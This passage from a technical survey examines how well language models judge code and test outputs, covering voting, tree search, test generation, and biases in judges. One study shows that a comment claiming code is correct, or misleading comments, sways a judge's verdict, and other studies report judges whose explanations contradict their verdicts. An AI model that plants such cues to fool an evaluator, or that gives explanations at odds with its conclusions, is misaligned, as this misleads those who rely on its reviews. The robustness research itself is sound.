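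2. The judge, usually a smaller model, answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the program. A majority vote over the answers, together with an overall assessment, gives a provisional verdict.
3. The judge then plays the part of an interpreter. It receives a test input without the expected output, works through the program line by line and writes down the result. It does this several times per test, and the majority decides whether the program passes.
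4. If the provisional verdict matches the result of the simulated tests, that series of questions earns a reward.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 with other series of questions, favouring choices that earned rewards before. It then draws its final verdict from one of them, with a better chance for those that earned more.

Monte Carlo tree search chooses the questions, hence the name. The table shows how often DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, an open model from 2024, judged programs correctly on 100 contest-level APPS tasks.

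| Method | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| One direct verdict | 41 |
| Majority vote over all the yes-or-no questions | 54 |
| Tree search that rewards agreement with a majority vote | 65 |
| Tree search that rewards agreement with simulated tests | 78 |
| Full MCTS-Judge | 80 |

Changing the reward from a majority vote to simulated tests added 13 points, so tracing the program on specific inputs produced a gain that voting alone did not. Part of the jump from 41 to 80 percent comes from a weak start, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The four other judges started at 56 to 65 percent and gained 6 to 17 points.

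The judges in these experiments also saw a reference solution, which an arbiter never has. When Wang and colleagues left it out for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy stayed at 62 percent on APPS but fell from 71.8 to 65.8 percent on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use many software libraries, and from 74.7 to 69.5 percent on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five programming languages. The method still works without a reference, at least with this model, but the 80 percent figure comes from an easier problem than arbitration.

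It is also odd to simulate programs that a computer could run. Wang and colleagues object to real execution because it needs handwritten tests and an isolated environment, but GPT-4o had already written the tests. Simulation makes more sense for code that is unsafe to run or depends on missing software.

### Voting on an expected output

Self-consistency became popular through arithmetic problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports results for PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model answered 56.5 percent of the problems correctly with one reasoning trace per problem and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 traces.

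Expected outputs suit this method because a given input usually has one correct output, so sound traces should end in the same place. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, built a tool on this idea, ConVerTest, which writes tests without a reference solution:

1. A model writes test stubs. A stub contains an input and a function call but no expected output, such as "median([5, 1, 4, 2]) should equal …".
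2. The model completes each stub many times, and ConVerTest keeps the most frequent completion. It compares the structure of the completions, so differences in variable names don't split the vote.
3. Separately, the model writes several programs for the task. It drafts each one, asks itself questions about possible flaws, answers them and revises the draft.
4. ConVerTest runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
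5. It gives each group an agreement score.
6. It takes a program from the highest-scoring group as a stand-in for the reference solution and discards every test that this program fails.

The agreement score is

score = (number of tests passed) × √(number of programs in the group).

Suppose the tests are the four lists from the earlier table with their correct medians, and the model has written one copy of program A and three of program B. A passes all four tests and scores 4 × √1 = 4. B passes only the two tests with odd-length lists, so it scores 2 × √3, or about 3.5, and A is selected. CodeT's score has no square root, so it would give A 4 and B 6. The square root makes it harder for a faulty program to be selected because it has many copies, though five copies of B would still outscore A.

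The score does not help if the tests contain the same mistake as the programs. If most traces treat the lower middle value as the median, the vote sets the expected output to 2 for both even-length lists. B then passes all four tests and A passes only two, so ConVerTest picks B and keeps both wrong tests.

The table gives the percentage of tests that were valid, meaning the benchmark's reference solution passed them. BigCodeBench-Hard is a harder subset of BigCodeBench, and LBPP is a set of 161 Python problems written by hand to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. All three models are from 2025.

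| Tasks | Model | Whole test in one step | Stub, then one completion | Stub, then a vote | Full ConVerTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 62 | 70 | 76 | 91 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma 12B | 35 | 45 | 51 | 90 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5 mini | 61 | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54 | 60 | 73 | 88 |
| LBPP | Gemma 12B | 38 | 45 | 53 | 84 |
| LBPP | GPT-5 mini | 70 | 74 | 77 | 84 |

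Taherkhani and colleagues report that self-consistency raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 19 percentage points over writing the whole test in one step. That gain includes the benefit of choosing the input first, and the vote itself added 3 to 13 points. Checking the tests against programs added another 7 to 39 points, and the whole pipeline gained 14 to 55 points over the same baseline.

Most of the final validity comes from the cross-check. In a version of ConVerTest with simpler code generation, removing the vote lowered validity on LBPP from 89 to 86 percent with Qwen3-Coder and left it at 84 percent with Gemma. The cross-check discards suspicious tests but doesn't correct them. It kept 89 to 96 percent of the valid tests, but if the original tests are poor, too few may remain. With GPT-5 mini on LBPP, the tests that survived from one-step generation ran only 65 percent of the lines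 of code, compared with 91 percent for the full pipeline.

The researchers also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. The largest group, with 28 tests, expected behaviour that the specification did not require, and another 12 tests came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. Both kinds of error can easily recur across votes, and voting does not correct an error that the votes share.

### Votes on inputs that expose bugs

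ConVerTest's figures cover all the inputs its models wrote, including easy ones. An arbiter judges only inputs on which candidate programs disagree, and these may be harder than average. Prasad and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which a model must write a test that exposes a bug in a given program. In one example, a function should return the next palindrome after a number. The faulty version works for multiples of 10, so testing it on 120 doesn't expose the bug, but testing it on 123, for which the correct answer is 131, does.

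One experiment used 170 programs with subtle bugs. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests from the task description alone, 26 percent of its inputs exposed the bug and 57 percent of its expected outputs were right. When it saw the faulty program and had to write a test that the program would fail, 40 percent of the inputs exposed the bug but only 41 percent of the expected outputs were right. The share of tests that both exposed the bug and had the right expected output barely changed, from 13.5 to 14.7 percent.

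The share of correct outputs may have dropped because the inputs were harder, or because the faulty code, which the first prompt did not include, misled the model. GPT-4o's inputs, however, exposed the bug 55 percent of the time, up from 24 percent, and its expected outputs were slightly more accurate than before, so the trade-off may matter less for stronger models.

UTGen is a training method that teaches a model to write test inputs that expose bugs and to predict the correct outputs for those inputs. It starts from correct programs, has a model add bugs to them, and collects inputs that expose the bugs. The correct programs supply the expected outputs. Training on this data raised the share of tests that succeeded at both tasks from 14.7 to 20.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

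A second tool, UTDebug, uses such tests to repair programs. For each input, the model writes eight reasoning traces, and UTDebug keeps the expected output that a majority of them reach or discards the input if there is no majority. The model then revises the program, and UTDebug accepts the revision only if it passes more of the generated tests than the old version. The table shows the percentage of 325 faulty programs that Qwen2.5 7B repaired.

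| Source of the tests | With voting | Without voting |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the task description | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Written by the UTGen model | 37.5 | 26.2 |

Voting added 11.4 points with UTGen's tests and 4.0 with ordinary ones. Without voting, UTGen's tests, which are designed to expose bugs, led to fewer repairs than ordinary tests did, presumably because a wrong expected output pushes the model to change correct behaviour. Some of the benefit may come from discarding inputs without a majority rather than from the vote itself. Either way, the result is a good reason not to rely on a single trace for inputs that expose bugs.

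### When the correct answer loses the vote

UTDebug can discard an input and try another, but that doesn't help someone who needs an answer to one particular question. The correct answer may be among the samples but in the minority. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) looked for ways to recover it. They used mathematics questions, not programs, from three question sets, and tested three open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4). Each model answered 2,089 questions 24 times. Each set of 24 answers counted as one vote, which gave 6,267 votes across the three models. In 273 of these votes, the most frequent answer was wrong and the second most frequent was right.

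Increasing the number of samples on GSM8K from 24 to 56 left Llama's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two models' accuracy by 0.15 and 0.38 points. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting itself hurt small models on most hard science problems.

Cai and colleagues then tried to have the model overrule its own majority, and most of their attempts made things worse. These four used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K:

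| Attempt | Questions | Majority vote (%) | After the attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its answers before the vote | all 1,319 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| The model answers unclear questions more times | all 1,319 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| The model reads the competing traces, then solves again | 230 disputed | 77.0 | 70.9 |
| The model sees only the competing answers, then solves again | 119 disputed | 64.7 | 70.6 |

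They also ran a tournament in which the model compared summaries of the reasoning behind each answer. The tournament changed ten answers, correcting one and making six correct answers wrong.

In the last two rows of the table, reading the traces hurt the arbiter's accuracy, while seeing only the answers improved it. Judges of programs similarly did better in some experiments when they saw outputs instead of code. A persuasive but wrong trace may mislead a model that would have solved the problem correctly by itself. However, the two rows cover different questions, and the gain in the last row is seven questions out of 119, which the researchers chose because the minority answer had strong support.

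The method that worked treats the majority as correct unless enough other evidence points the other way. It compares the two most frequent answers using three counts for each:

- *b*, the number of original samples that gave the answer
- *f*, the number of times the model reached it after first stating in one sentence what the question asks
- *g*, the number of times the model reached it after receiving one interpretation of the question as a hypothesis to work from

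With 1 for the majority answer and 2 for its rival, the score is

Δ = log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)].

The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of those extra attempts that ended in one of the two answers, so a source that mostly produces other answers gets less weight. ARBITER switches to the rival if Δ is above zero.

In one case, the wrong answer had 18 of the original votes and the correct one had 4. The second count favoured the correct answer by 13 to 8, and the third by 4 to 0. If there were 24 attempts of the second kind and four of the third, the score is

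Δ = −1.34 + 0.39 + 1.61 = 0.66,

and ARBITER switches to the correct answer. Simply adding up all the answers would have kept the wrong one, by 26 to 21. The formula gives four re-solves more influence than 18 original votes, because it looks at how lopsided each source is and largely ignores how many samples it contains. Cai and colleagues chose this deliberately, since samples from one model tend to share mistakes. It also means that a few unanimous but mistaken re-solves can overturn a correct majority.

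Over all nine combinations of model and question set, ARBITER changed 168 answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, made 35 correct answers wrong, and replaced the other 55 wrong answers with different wrong answers. The net gain of 43 correct answers raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, but the method used more than twice as many samples per disputed question. No combination lost accuracy, and the largest gain was from 51.6 to 54.6 percent, for Llama on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. This small gain overall suggests that a model's own samples contain some evidence against a wrong majority, but not much that is easy to extract.

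### Agreement as a warning

Even if agreement rarely helps to correct an answer, it can help to predict whether the answer is right. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates three possible uses of a confidence score: ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, withholding the doubtful ones, and replacing wrong answers with right ones. Success at ranking doesn't guarantee success at replacing. The change in accuracy from a method that replaces doubtful answers is

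gain = P(replace) × [e·r − (1 − e)·h],

where e is the share of replaced answers that were wrong, r is the chance that replacing a wrong answer gives a right one, and h is the chance that replacing a right answer gives a wrong one.

ARBITER replaced 2.7 percent of answers. Of those, 79 percent had been wrong, and 59 percent of the wrong ones became right. Since ARBITER always switches to a different answer, every right answer it replaces becomes wrong, so h is 1. The gain is 0.027 × (0.79 × 0.59 − 0.21), or about 0.007. ARBITER was quite good at selecting wrong answers to replace, but the 21 percent of replaced answers that had been right cancelled almost half of its corrections.

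Sethi found a more extreme case with Qwen2.5 3B in a simple text game about household tasks. A controller reworded each prompt three times and measured how often the model repeated its proposed action. When one successful game and one failed game were picked at random, the successful one had higher agreement 99 percent of the time. But when the controller tried another action in response to low agreement, the model succeeded on the same 33 of 90 attempts as before, while using 4.3 times as many calls.

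Withholding answers when agreement was low worked better. A vote over four samples was right on 83.5 percent of 236 GSM8K problems, and on about 97 percent of the 142 problems with the most agreement. ConVerTest and UTDebug benefit from agreement in the same way, because they can drop a doubtful test and lose little. An arbiter could similarly pass disputed cases to a person, though this would not catch errors that the samples share.

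Sethi's formula also shows when an experiment is too small to detect a benefit. In a test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, the first answer was wrong on only four of 60 GSM8K problems. Statistical significance required at least six improvements, so even a perfect correction method could not have reached it. The three methods that could replace an answer never did so on these problems. Tests of an arbiter on HumanEval+ with a strong model have the same problem, because a simple vote already leaves almost no errors to correct.

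### Checking the reasoning itself

Voting compares only final answers, not the steps that led to them. Checking the steps could catch a wrong answer that every sample shares, but reading traces takes time, and some traces contradict the verdict that follows them. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the check in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*.

An agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash searched the code and explained the causes of 20 bugs from Google's internal projects. In each bug, a program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent ran five times on each bug, and people who read the 100 explanations judged 88 of them valid.

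A language model then translated each explanation into simple logical facts, such as "this variable has no value at line 375", "its value passes to that variable" and "the program uses that variable at line 2538". A logic engine checked whether the facts formed an unbroken chain from a variable without a value to the line where the program used it. If they did, the checker validated the explanation; otherwise, it answered "don't know".

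After one round of translation, the checker validated 18 of the 88 good explanations. The translation often left out facts from the explanation, so the researchers ran it five times and combined the results, which raised the number to 36. Those 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as translator, the checker validated 27 after one round. It validated none of the 12 faulty explanations. After the five combined rounds, the checker still answered "don't know" for 52 good explanations as well as the 12 faulty ones, so that answer is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

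An argument can pass validation even if it rests on false claims about the code, because the checker tests only whether the agent's claims support its conclusion. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the claims against the code to future work. Suppose a model traces program C and writes that C sorts the list, averages 2 and 4, and returns 3. Each step follows from the one before, and only a comparison with the code would show that C never sorts. Combining several translations makes this weakness slightly worse, because an added fact, true or false, can make the chain easier to complete but never harder.

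In a second experiment, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. ExPairT-LLM uses a similar query to find hidden differences within a cluster. The agent was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and in six of those it judged different programs equivalent. One pair differed only in the function that checked for missing data, with one version calling has_value and the other IsEmpty. The agent treated the functions as exact opposites based on their names, and it repeated the mistake even when it could read both definitions. In another pair, the two versions of a loop checked two conditions in different orders, and only one order prevented the program from reading outside its memory.

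The checker caught all six of these errors, partly because it treats functions with different names as different unless it has evidence to the contrary. A checker that rejected every claim of equivalence would also have caught all six, but it would have been right on 12 of the 20 pairs, the same as the agent. The actual checker was right on 15. It rejected three correct claims of equivalence, including one in which a developer had only rewritten a switch statement as a series of if statements.

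When two candidate programs can be run, an input on which their outputs differ shows that they disagree, with less work than a logical analysis of the trace. Logical checks also don't test the arbiter's reading of the specification, which is the harder part of its reasoning. For example, a logic engine can confirm that averaging 2 and 4 gives 3, but not that the user wanted an average.

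## Experiments that reveal consistent errors of judgement

Repeated votes do not correct an error that a model makes in the same direction every time. To find such errors, researchers give a judge programs known to be right or wrong, change a detail that should not affect the verdict, and count how often the verdict changes. In most of these experiments the judge sees code, whereas an arbiter can compare outputs without seeing the code that produced them. Hiding the code should remove errors that come from reading it, but not those that come from reading the specification.

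### Rejecting correct programs

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models a task description with a correct reference program and asked whether the program met the requirement, so the right answer was always yes. The tasks came from HumanEval, from MBPP and from QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly answered no for 48 percent of the programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 41 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 22 percent.

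Those rates are for a prompt that requested only a verdict. When the prompt also requested an explanation and a corrected program, GPT-4o's false rejections rose to 89 percent, while Gemini's rose only to 47 percent and Claude's to 33 percent. On MBPP, however, Claude's false rejections fell from 43 percent of the programs to 34 percent when the prompt requested an explanation as well as a verdict.

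This experiment contained no wrong programs, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. Jin and Chen (*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 2026) therefore paired each correct program with a faulty version, which gave over 1,400 programs, and tested five models. The table shows the HumanEval results. The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of faulty programs that it accepted.

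| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26 / 2 | 59 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26 / 9 | 23 / 7 | 34 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 26 / 2 | 34 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 57 / 17 | 87 / 7 | 84 / 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (2025) | 36 / 7 | 31 / 15 | 49 / 5 |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs, but its overall accuracy fell from 86 to 63 percent. On MBPP, the same prompt change prevented at most 19 false acceptances and caused 267 more false rejections. A developer who must catch every bug might accept this tradeoff, but most developers would stop reading the rejections.

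All three prompts told the model to give its verdict first, so the explanation came too late to influence it, and these results aren't evidence against reasoning traces. The request for an explanation or a fix itself changed the verdict, possibly because the longest prompt mentions explaining and fixing only in connection with a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer.

The exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longest prompt, the paper reports a false rejection rate of 36 percent, but 46 percent when the researchers measured it again before testing a remedy. GPT-4o's rate with the shortest prompt was 48 percent in the 2025 study and 26 percent in the 2026 one. The 10-point rise for Claude in the table could therefore be noise, but the 47-point rise for GPT-4o is much too large for that. Some of the rejections may also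 be reasonable, since the judge may have read a vague MBPP task differently from whoever wrote the reference program.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by their main complaint. Alleged flaws in the program's logic accounted for 48 percent, usually without an input that would show the flaw. Requirements that the task did not contain accounted for 14 percent, alleged boundary errors, such as "less than" in place of "at most", for 13 percent, and misreadings of the task for 12 percent. An arbiter that sees only outputs can't make false claims about the code's logic, but it can miscalculate the answer, misread the task, or add a requirement. For example, it might reject a median of 3 because it requires a decimal.

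The effect of a judge's strictness also depends on the form of the question. An overly strict judge can reject every output when asked whether each one is correct, but if it must choose between outputs of 3 and 2, equal suspicion of both does not affect its choice. A general tendency to reject should therefore cause more errors on yes-or-no questions, and on multiple-choice questions with a "none of these" option, than in a forced choice between outputs.

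### Remedies for false rejection

In the 2025 study, two longer prompts reduced false rejections in most cases. One had the model list the obligations in the task and check the code against each. The other had it describe what the task requires and what the code does, then compare the two. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 48 to 15 percent. Both prompts put the analysis before the verdict, which plausibly explains the improvement. But Jin and Chen tested them only on correct programs, so the prompts may just have made the models more likely to accept any program.

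The 2026 study tested a filter meant to correct false rejections by running code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes, the filter changes the rejection to an acceptance. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the judge receives the failed tests and tries again, at most twice. Across the five models, the average false rejection rate fell from 55 to 16 percent on HumanEval and from 69 to 29 percent on MBPP. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

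An arbiter could not use this filter as it stands, because the benchmark's tests contain the correct outputs. Anyone who has those tests can run the program on them and has little need for a judge. The filter also corrects errors that the long prompt caused. On MBPP, GPT-4o still rejected 40 percent of correct programs with the filter, compared with 36 percent when it gave only a verdict, without the filter.

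One part of the method compares the original program with the fix, which doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. If both return the same result on every valid input tried, the judge has not identified anything that needs to change. If their results differ on an input, that input is a distinguishing input, and an arbiter can decide between the two outputs. Jin and Chen used this check together with the benchmark's tests, so their results don't show how well it works alone.

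### Explanations that contradict the verdict

Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each explanation matched its verdict, without judging the program again. On MBPP, when the prompt requested a verdict and an explanation, GPT-4o marked 141 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations as contradicting the verdict or too unclear to support it, compared with 60 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 10 of its own. The paper doesn't give rates, but the MBPP set had a little over 1,000 programs, so Gemini's figure is about 13 percent if it explained every verdict. When the prompt also requested a fix, Claude's count rose to 89 and Gemini's fell to 97.

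GPT-4o and Gemini tended to contradict themselves in opposite ways. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93 percent were rejections with an explanation that supported the program. Of Gemini's 147, 88 percent were acceptances with an explanation that pointed out a fault. A reader who sees only Gemini's "yes" would miss the objection that follows it.

A judge's explanation can also support its verdict but be wrong about the cause. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation matched the symptom 98 percent of the time but the type of bug only 59 percent of the time. The symptom is easy to match because it is usually "incorrect output". In one example, a program that counts digits stops when the remaining number is 12 instead of 0. The judge correctly predicted the program's wrong counts but described the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark classed it as a wrong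 value. This is partly a disagreement over labels, so the 59 percent figure probably understates how often the explanation would have helped a programmer.

This mismatch between verdict and explanation could just as easily occur when a judge chooses between outputs, because it is in the judge's own text and not in the code. It would not be visible in ExPairT-LLM, whose arbiter returns only a label. A system could ask for an explanation and discard any verdict that contradicts it, but Jin and Chen used their check only to measure the problem.

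### Taking what the code does for what it should do

A judge that reads a program has two descriptions of the task, the specification and the code, and the code is usually more precise. If they conflict, the judge may rely on the code and conclude that the program is correct because its output matches what the code says to do.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) was among the first studies to measure this. The researchers showed a model the Java code under test and an *assertion*, a line in a test that states the expected result, such as "median([5, 1, 4, 2]) should equal 3". They asked the model whether the assertion was correct. They then replaced the code with a version containing a small artificial bug and kept the assertion the same. The bug did not change the expected result, so the model should have given the same verdict.

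The table shows how often each model accepted correct assertions when given the whole Java class and its documentation. The results for GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from 2025, come from a later revision of the paper.

| Model | Code is correct (%) | Code is faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 46.6 |
| Codestral | 80.6 | 72.0 |
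| GPT-5 mini | 92.5 | 65.4 |

A judge that rejects a correct assertion about faulty code in effect accepts the bug. If program C is the code under test, the assertion that the median is 3 would fail and expose the missing sort. A judge that traces C, gets 2.5 and rejects the assertion as wrong removes that test.

GPT-5 mini had the highest acceptance rate for correct assertions when the code shown with them was correct, and also the largest drop when the code was faulty. With correct code, it rejected fewer than 8 percent of correct assertions, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4o mini. This kind of false rejection appears to have become much rarer, but the influence of the code has not lessened. This is probably because a model has to follow code accurately to notice that an assertion contradicts it, so a stronger model is more likely to reject a correct assertion when the code is faulty.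 Showing GPT-5 mini the whole class instead of one documented method raised its acceptance rate by about 10 points with correct code but only 1 point with faulty code.

Konstantinou and colleagues tested two separate changes to the prompt with GPT-4o mini. One asked for a summary of the method first, and the other warned that the code might be buggy. Accuracy changed slightly, but neither change stopped the model from relying mainly on the code.

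Clues about the programmer's intention did help. One developer named a test shouldThrowForExistingPath, which states what the program should do. When the researchers replaced such names with test0 and var0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on developer-written tests fell from 62.5 to 47.1 percent. An arbiter should get the same kind of information from the specification, which is a reason to make the specification as complete as possible.

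Another result from this study seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' observation that models select outputs better than they predict them. GPT-4o mini wrote a passing assertion 77 percent of the time, but correctly judged only 63 percent of existing assertions about correct code. However, the comparison favours writing, because the model could simply describe what the correct code did, and any passing assertion counted, however trivial. In some of the judging errors, the model also assessed something other than correctness. For example, it rejected one correct assertion on the grounds that it did not test anything meaningful.

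The experiment does not test the situation an arbiter faces, where a wrong output always matches the program that produced it. The researchers did not choose their wrong assertions to match the faulty code. If an arbiter sees B's code beside the output 2, the code supports that answer. Seeing A's code as well might reduce the effect, because the two programs contradict each other, or it might lead the arbiter to choose whichever program looks more professional.

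Hiding the code from the judge removes this error by design, but it is less clear how much accuracy this gains. TRAILS did better than a judge that read code, but it also changed several other things. Showing the judge execution results is a weaker remedy. It added only 1.0 to 2.8 points in the S∗ experiment, and it doesn't stop a judge from assuming that what a program does is what it was meant to do.

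### Accepting wrong programs

The low rate of false acceptance in the HumanEval table above may not hold for programs written by models. People deliberately inserted the bugs in the table's faulty programs, and a judge may find those easier to spot than the mistakes models make.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models, the newest of them GPT-4-turbo, write functions for tasks from CoderEval, a set of Java and Python problems. Each model then judged every function, one at a time, from the description and the code. The researchers had first removed tasks with unreliable tests, including nine Java tasks where an empty function passed and 17 more where a function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0, passed.

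GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it accepted 50 percent of the wrong Java functions, compared with 72 percent of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35 percent of the wrong functions and 46 percent of the correct ones. The gap between the two rates is 22 points for Java and 11 for Python, where a perfect judge would score 100 and a random one 0.

To test whether the judges understood the programs they had correctly accepted, the researchers made two altered versions of 332 of them, one with an artificial bug and one that looked different but behaved identically, for example with a "for" loop rewritten as a "while" loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97 percent of the Python versions with a bug, a far higher rate than for incorrect programs written by models. But it also rejected 36 percent of the equivalent Python versions and 21 percent of the equivalent Java ones, although it had accepted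 the originals. Some of its success with the artificial bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject altered code.

Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the false acceptances by all eight models. In 37 percent of them, the judge had missed wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a check for an empty value that the description explicitly required. In 32 percent, it lacked enough information about the surrounding project, and in 27 percent, the description was ambiguous. Of the false rejections, 33 percent were based on faults that did not exist, including some in statements that were not in the function, and 19 percent were based on a misreading of the code.

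An arbiter that sees only outputs avoids misunderstanding the code, but an ambiguous description will mislead it just as much. It does not have to notice a missing check for empty values, but the outputs will reveal the fault only if someone supplies an input with an empty value. The study did not test hiding the code or showing execution results. It tried four prompts, including two that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and none made much difference. The models tested are old, and the GPT-5 mini results above suggest that current ones would do considerably better.

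### Comments, names and unused code

Comments and variable names don't affect what a program returns. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested whether such details affect a judge. They collected 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution per problem. They removed all comments from the solutions, then made one change at a time. The judges were six models from 2024 and early 2025, which reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

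The table gives results for Python. The first number is the percentage of correct programs the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of wrong programs it accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 37 | 80 / 37 | 64 / 19 | 49 / 17 |
| Comment claiming the code is correct | 92 / 49 | 88 / 48 | 83 / 35 | 83 / 42 |
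| Comments describing a different task | 61 / 18 | 69 / 24 | 49 / 15 | 25 / 7 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87 / 45 | 84 / 48 | 73 / 31 | 50 / 18 |

The two numbers in a cell tend to rise and fall together. For GPT-4o, the difference between them stays between 42 and 48 points, so the changes altered how readily it accepted any program but had little effect on its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. Llama was rejecting so many correct programs that the comment claiming the program was correct raised its average accuracy from 66 to 71 percent, even though the comment carried no information.

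Comments describing a different task did slightly more harm in Java, where they cut the acceptance of correct programs by 26.7 points for GPT-4o and 29.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B. A similar problem could arise in practice if a model misreads a task and states its misreading in a comment, which could lead the judge to accept the misreading as the requirement. The experiment did not test that case, because its comments matched neither the task nor the program.

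The effect of random names is odd, since people find such names harder to read. Longer names and longer programs both increased it. When the researchers added eight functions that the program never used, Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs rose from 37 to 53 percent. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across the six judges.

As a possible remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases before judging. The average effect of the six kinds of change fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. But accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6 to 66.8 percent.

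Removing comments before judging would eliminate their effect on the judge, but it may discard useful information. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that judges did better when they saw a model's full response, with its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code. An arbiter that compares outputs rarely has to make this choice, because comments, names and unused functions don't appear in the output. But if a program prints text, a judge could respond to a line that ends with "verified" much as it would to a comment.

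### The order of the options

The order in which a judge sees two answers can substantially change its accuracy. CodeJudgeBench tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, showing each pair in both orders. The pairs were based on LiveCodeBench problems, and most of the answers were written by strong models of 2025 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the judges gave somewhat unstable verdicts, including the models that reason at length before answering, which did best. Qwen3-8B, a small model of this kind, beat models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges.

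In 840 of the pairs, the judge gets no code, only a problem and two tests. Each test has an input and an expected output, and the judge has to pick the test with the right output. This is close to arbitration, except that the two tests use different inputs, so the judge can't compare the outputs directly. These pairs seem to be harder than the ones with code. Based on how many strong judges got each pair right, the researchers classed 59 percent of them as hard, compared with 39 percent of the pairs of whole programs. Even without code to read, the judge still has to work out the right output.

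Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of order on these pairs. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, the accuracy was:

| Type of pair | Right answer first (%) | Right answer second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| Two repairs of a faulty program | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| Two tests, without code | 58.4 | 71.1 |

The order effect was largest for the pairs without code, so it clearly applies to judging outputs. The exact figures should be read with some caution because the general-purpose Qwen judge returned a verdict in the required format for only about 44 percent of inputs.

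A simple model helps to interpret the last row. Suppose the judge knows the right answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses on the others, choosing the second option with probability *s*. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)(1 − s) when the right answer comes first, and

k + (1 − k)s when it comes second.

The two observed values give k = 0.30 and s = 0.59. Under these assumptions, the judge guessed on 70 percent of the pairs, with a moderate preference for the second option. The results by difficulty fit this interpretation. The order changed accuracy by less than one point on easy pairs of programs and by 12 points on hard ones.

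Asking twice with the order swapped, or choosing the order at random, prevents position in the prompt from systematically favoring either output, but it doesn't make the judge better at identifying the correct one. If the verdict changes with the order, the judge probably can't distinguish the correct output, and a tournament could record a tie or pass the question to a person.

### Order effects on human preference

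The most precise figures for large recent models come from a different task, predicting which of two suggestions a developer picked. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected over 500 such choices in each of three settings: code completions, edits to existing code, and answers in a chat. Thirteen judges tried to predict the choices, and the researchers showed each pair of suggestions in both orders to the judges that were language models.

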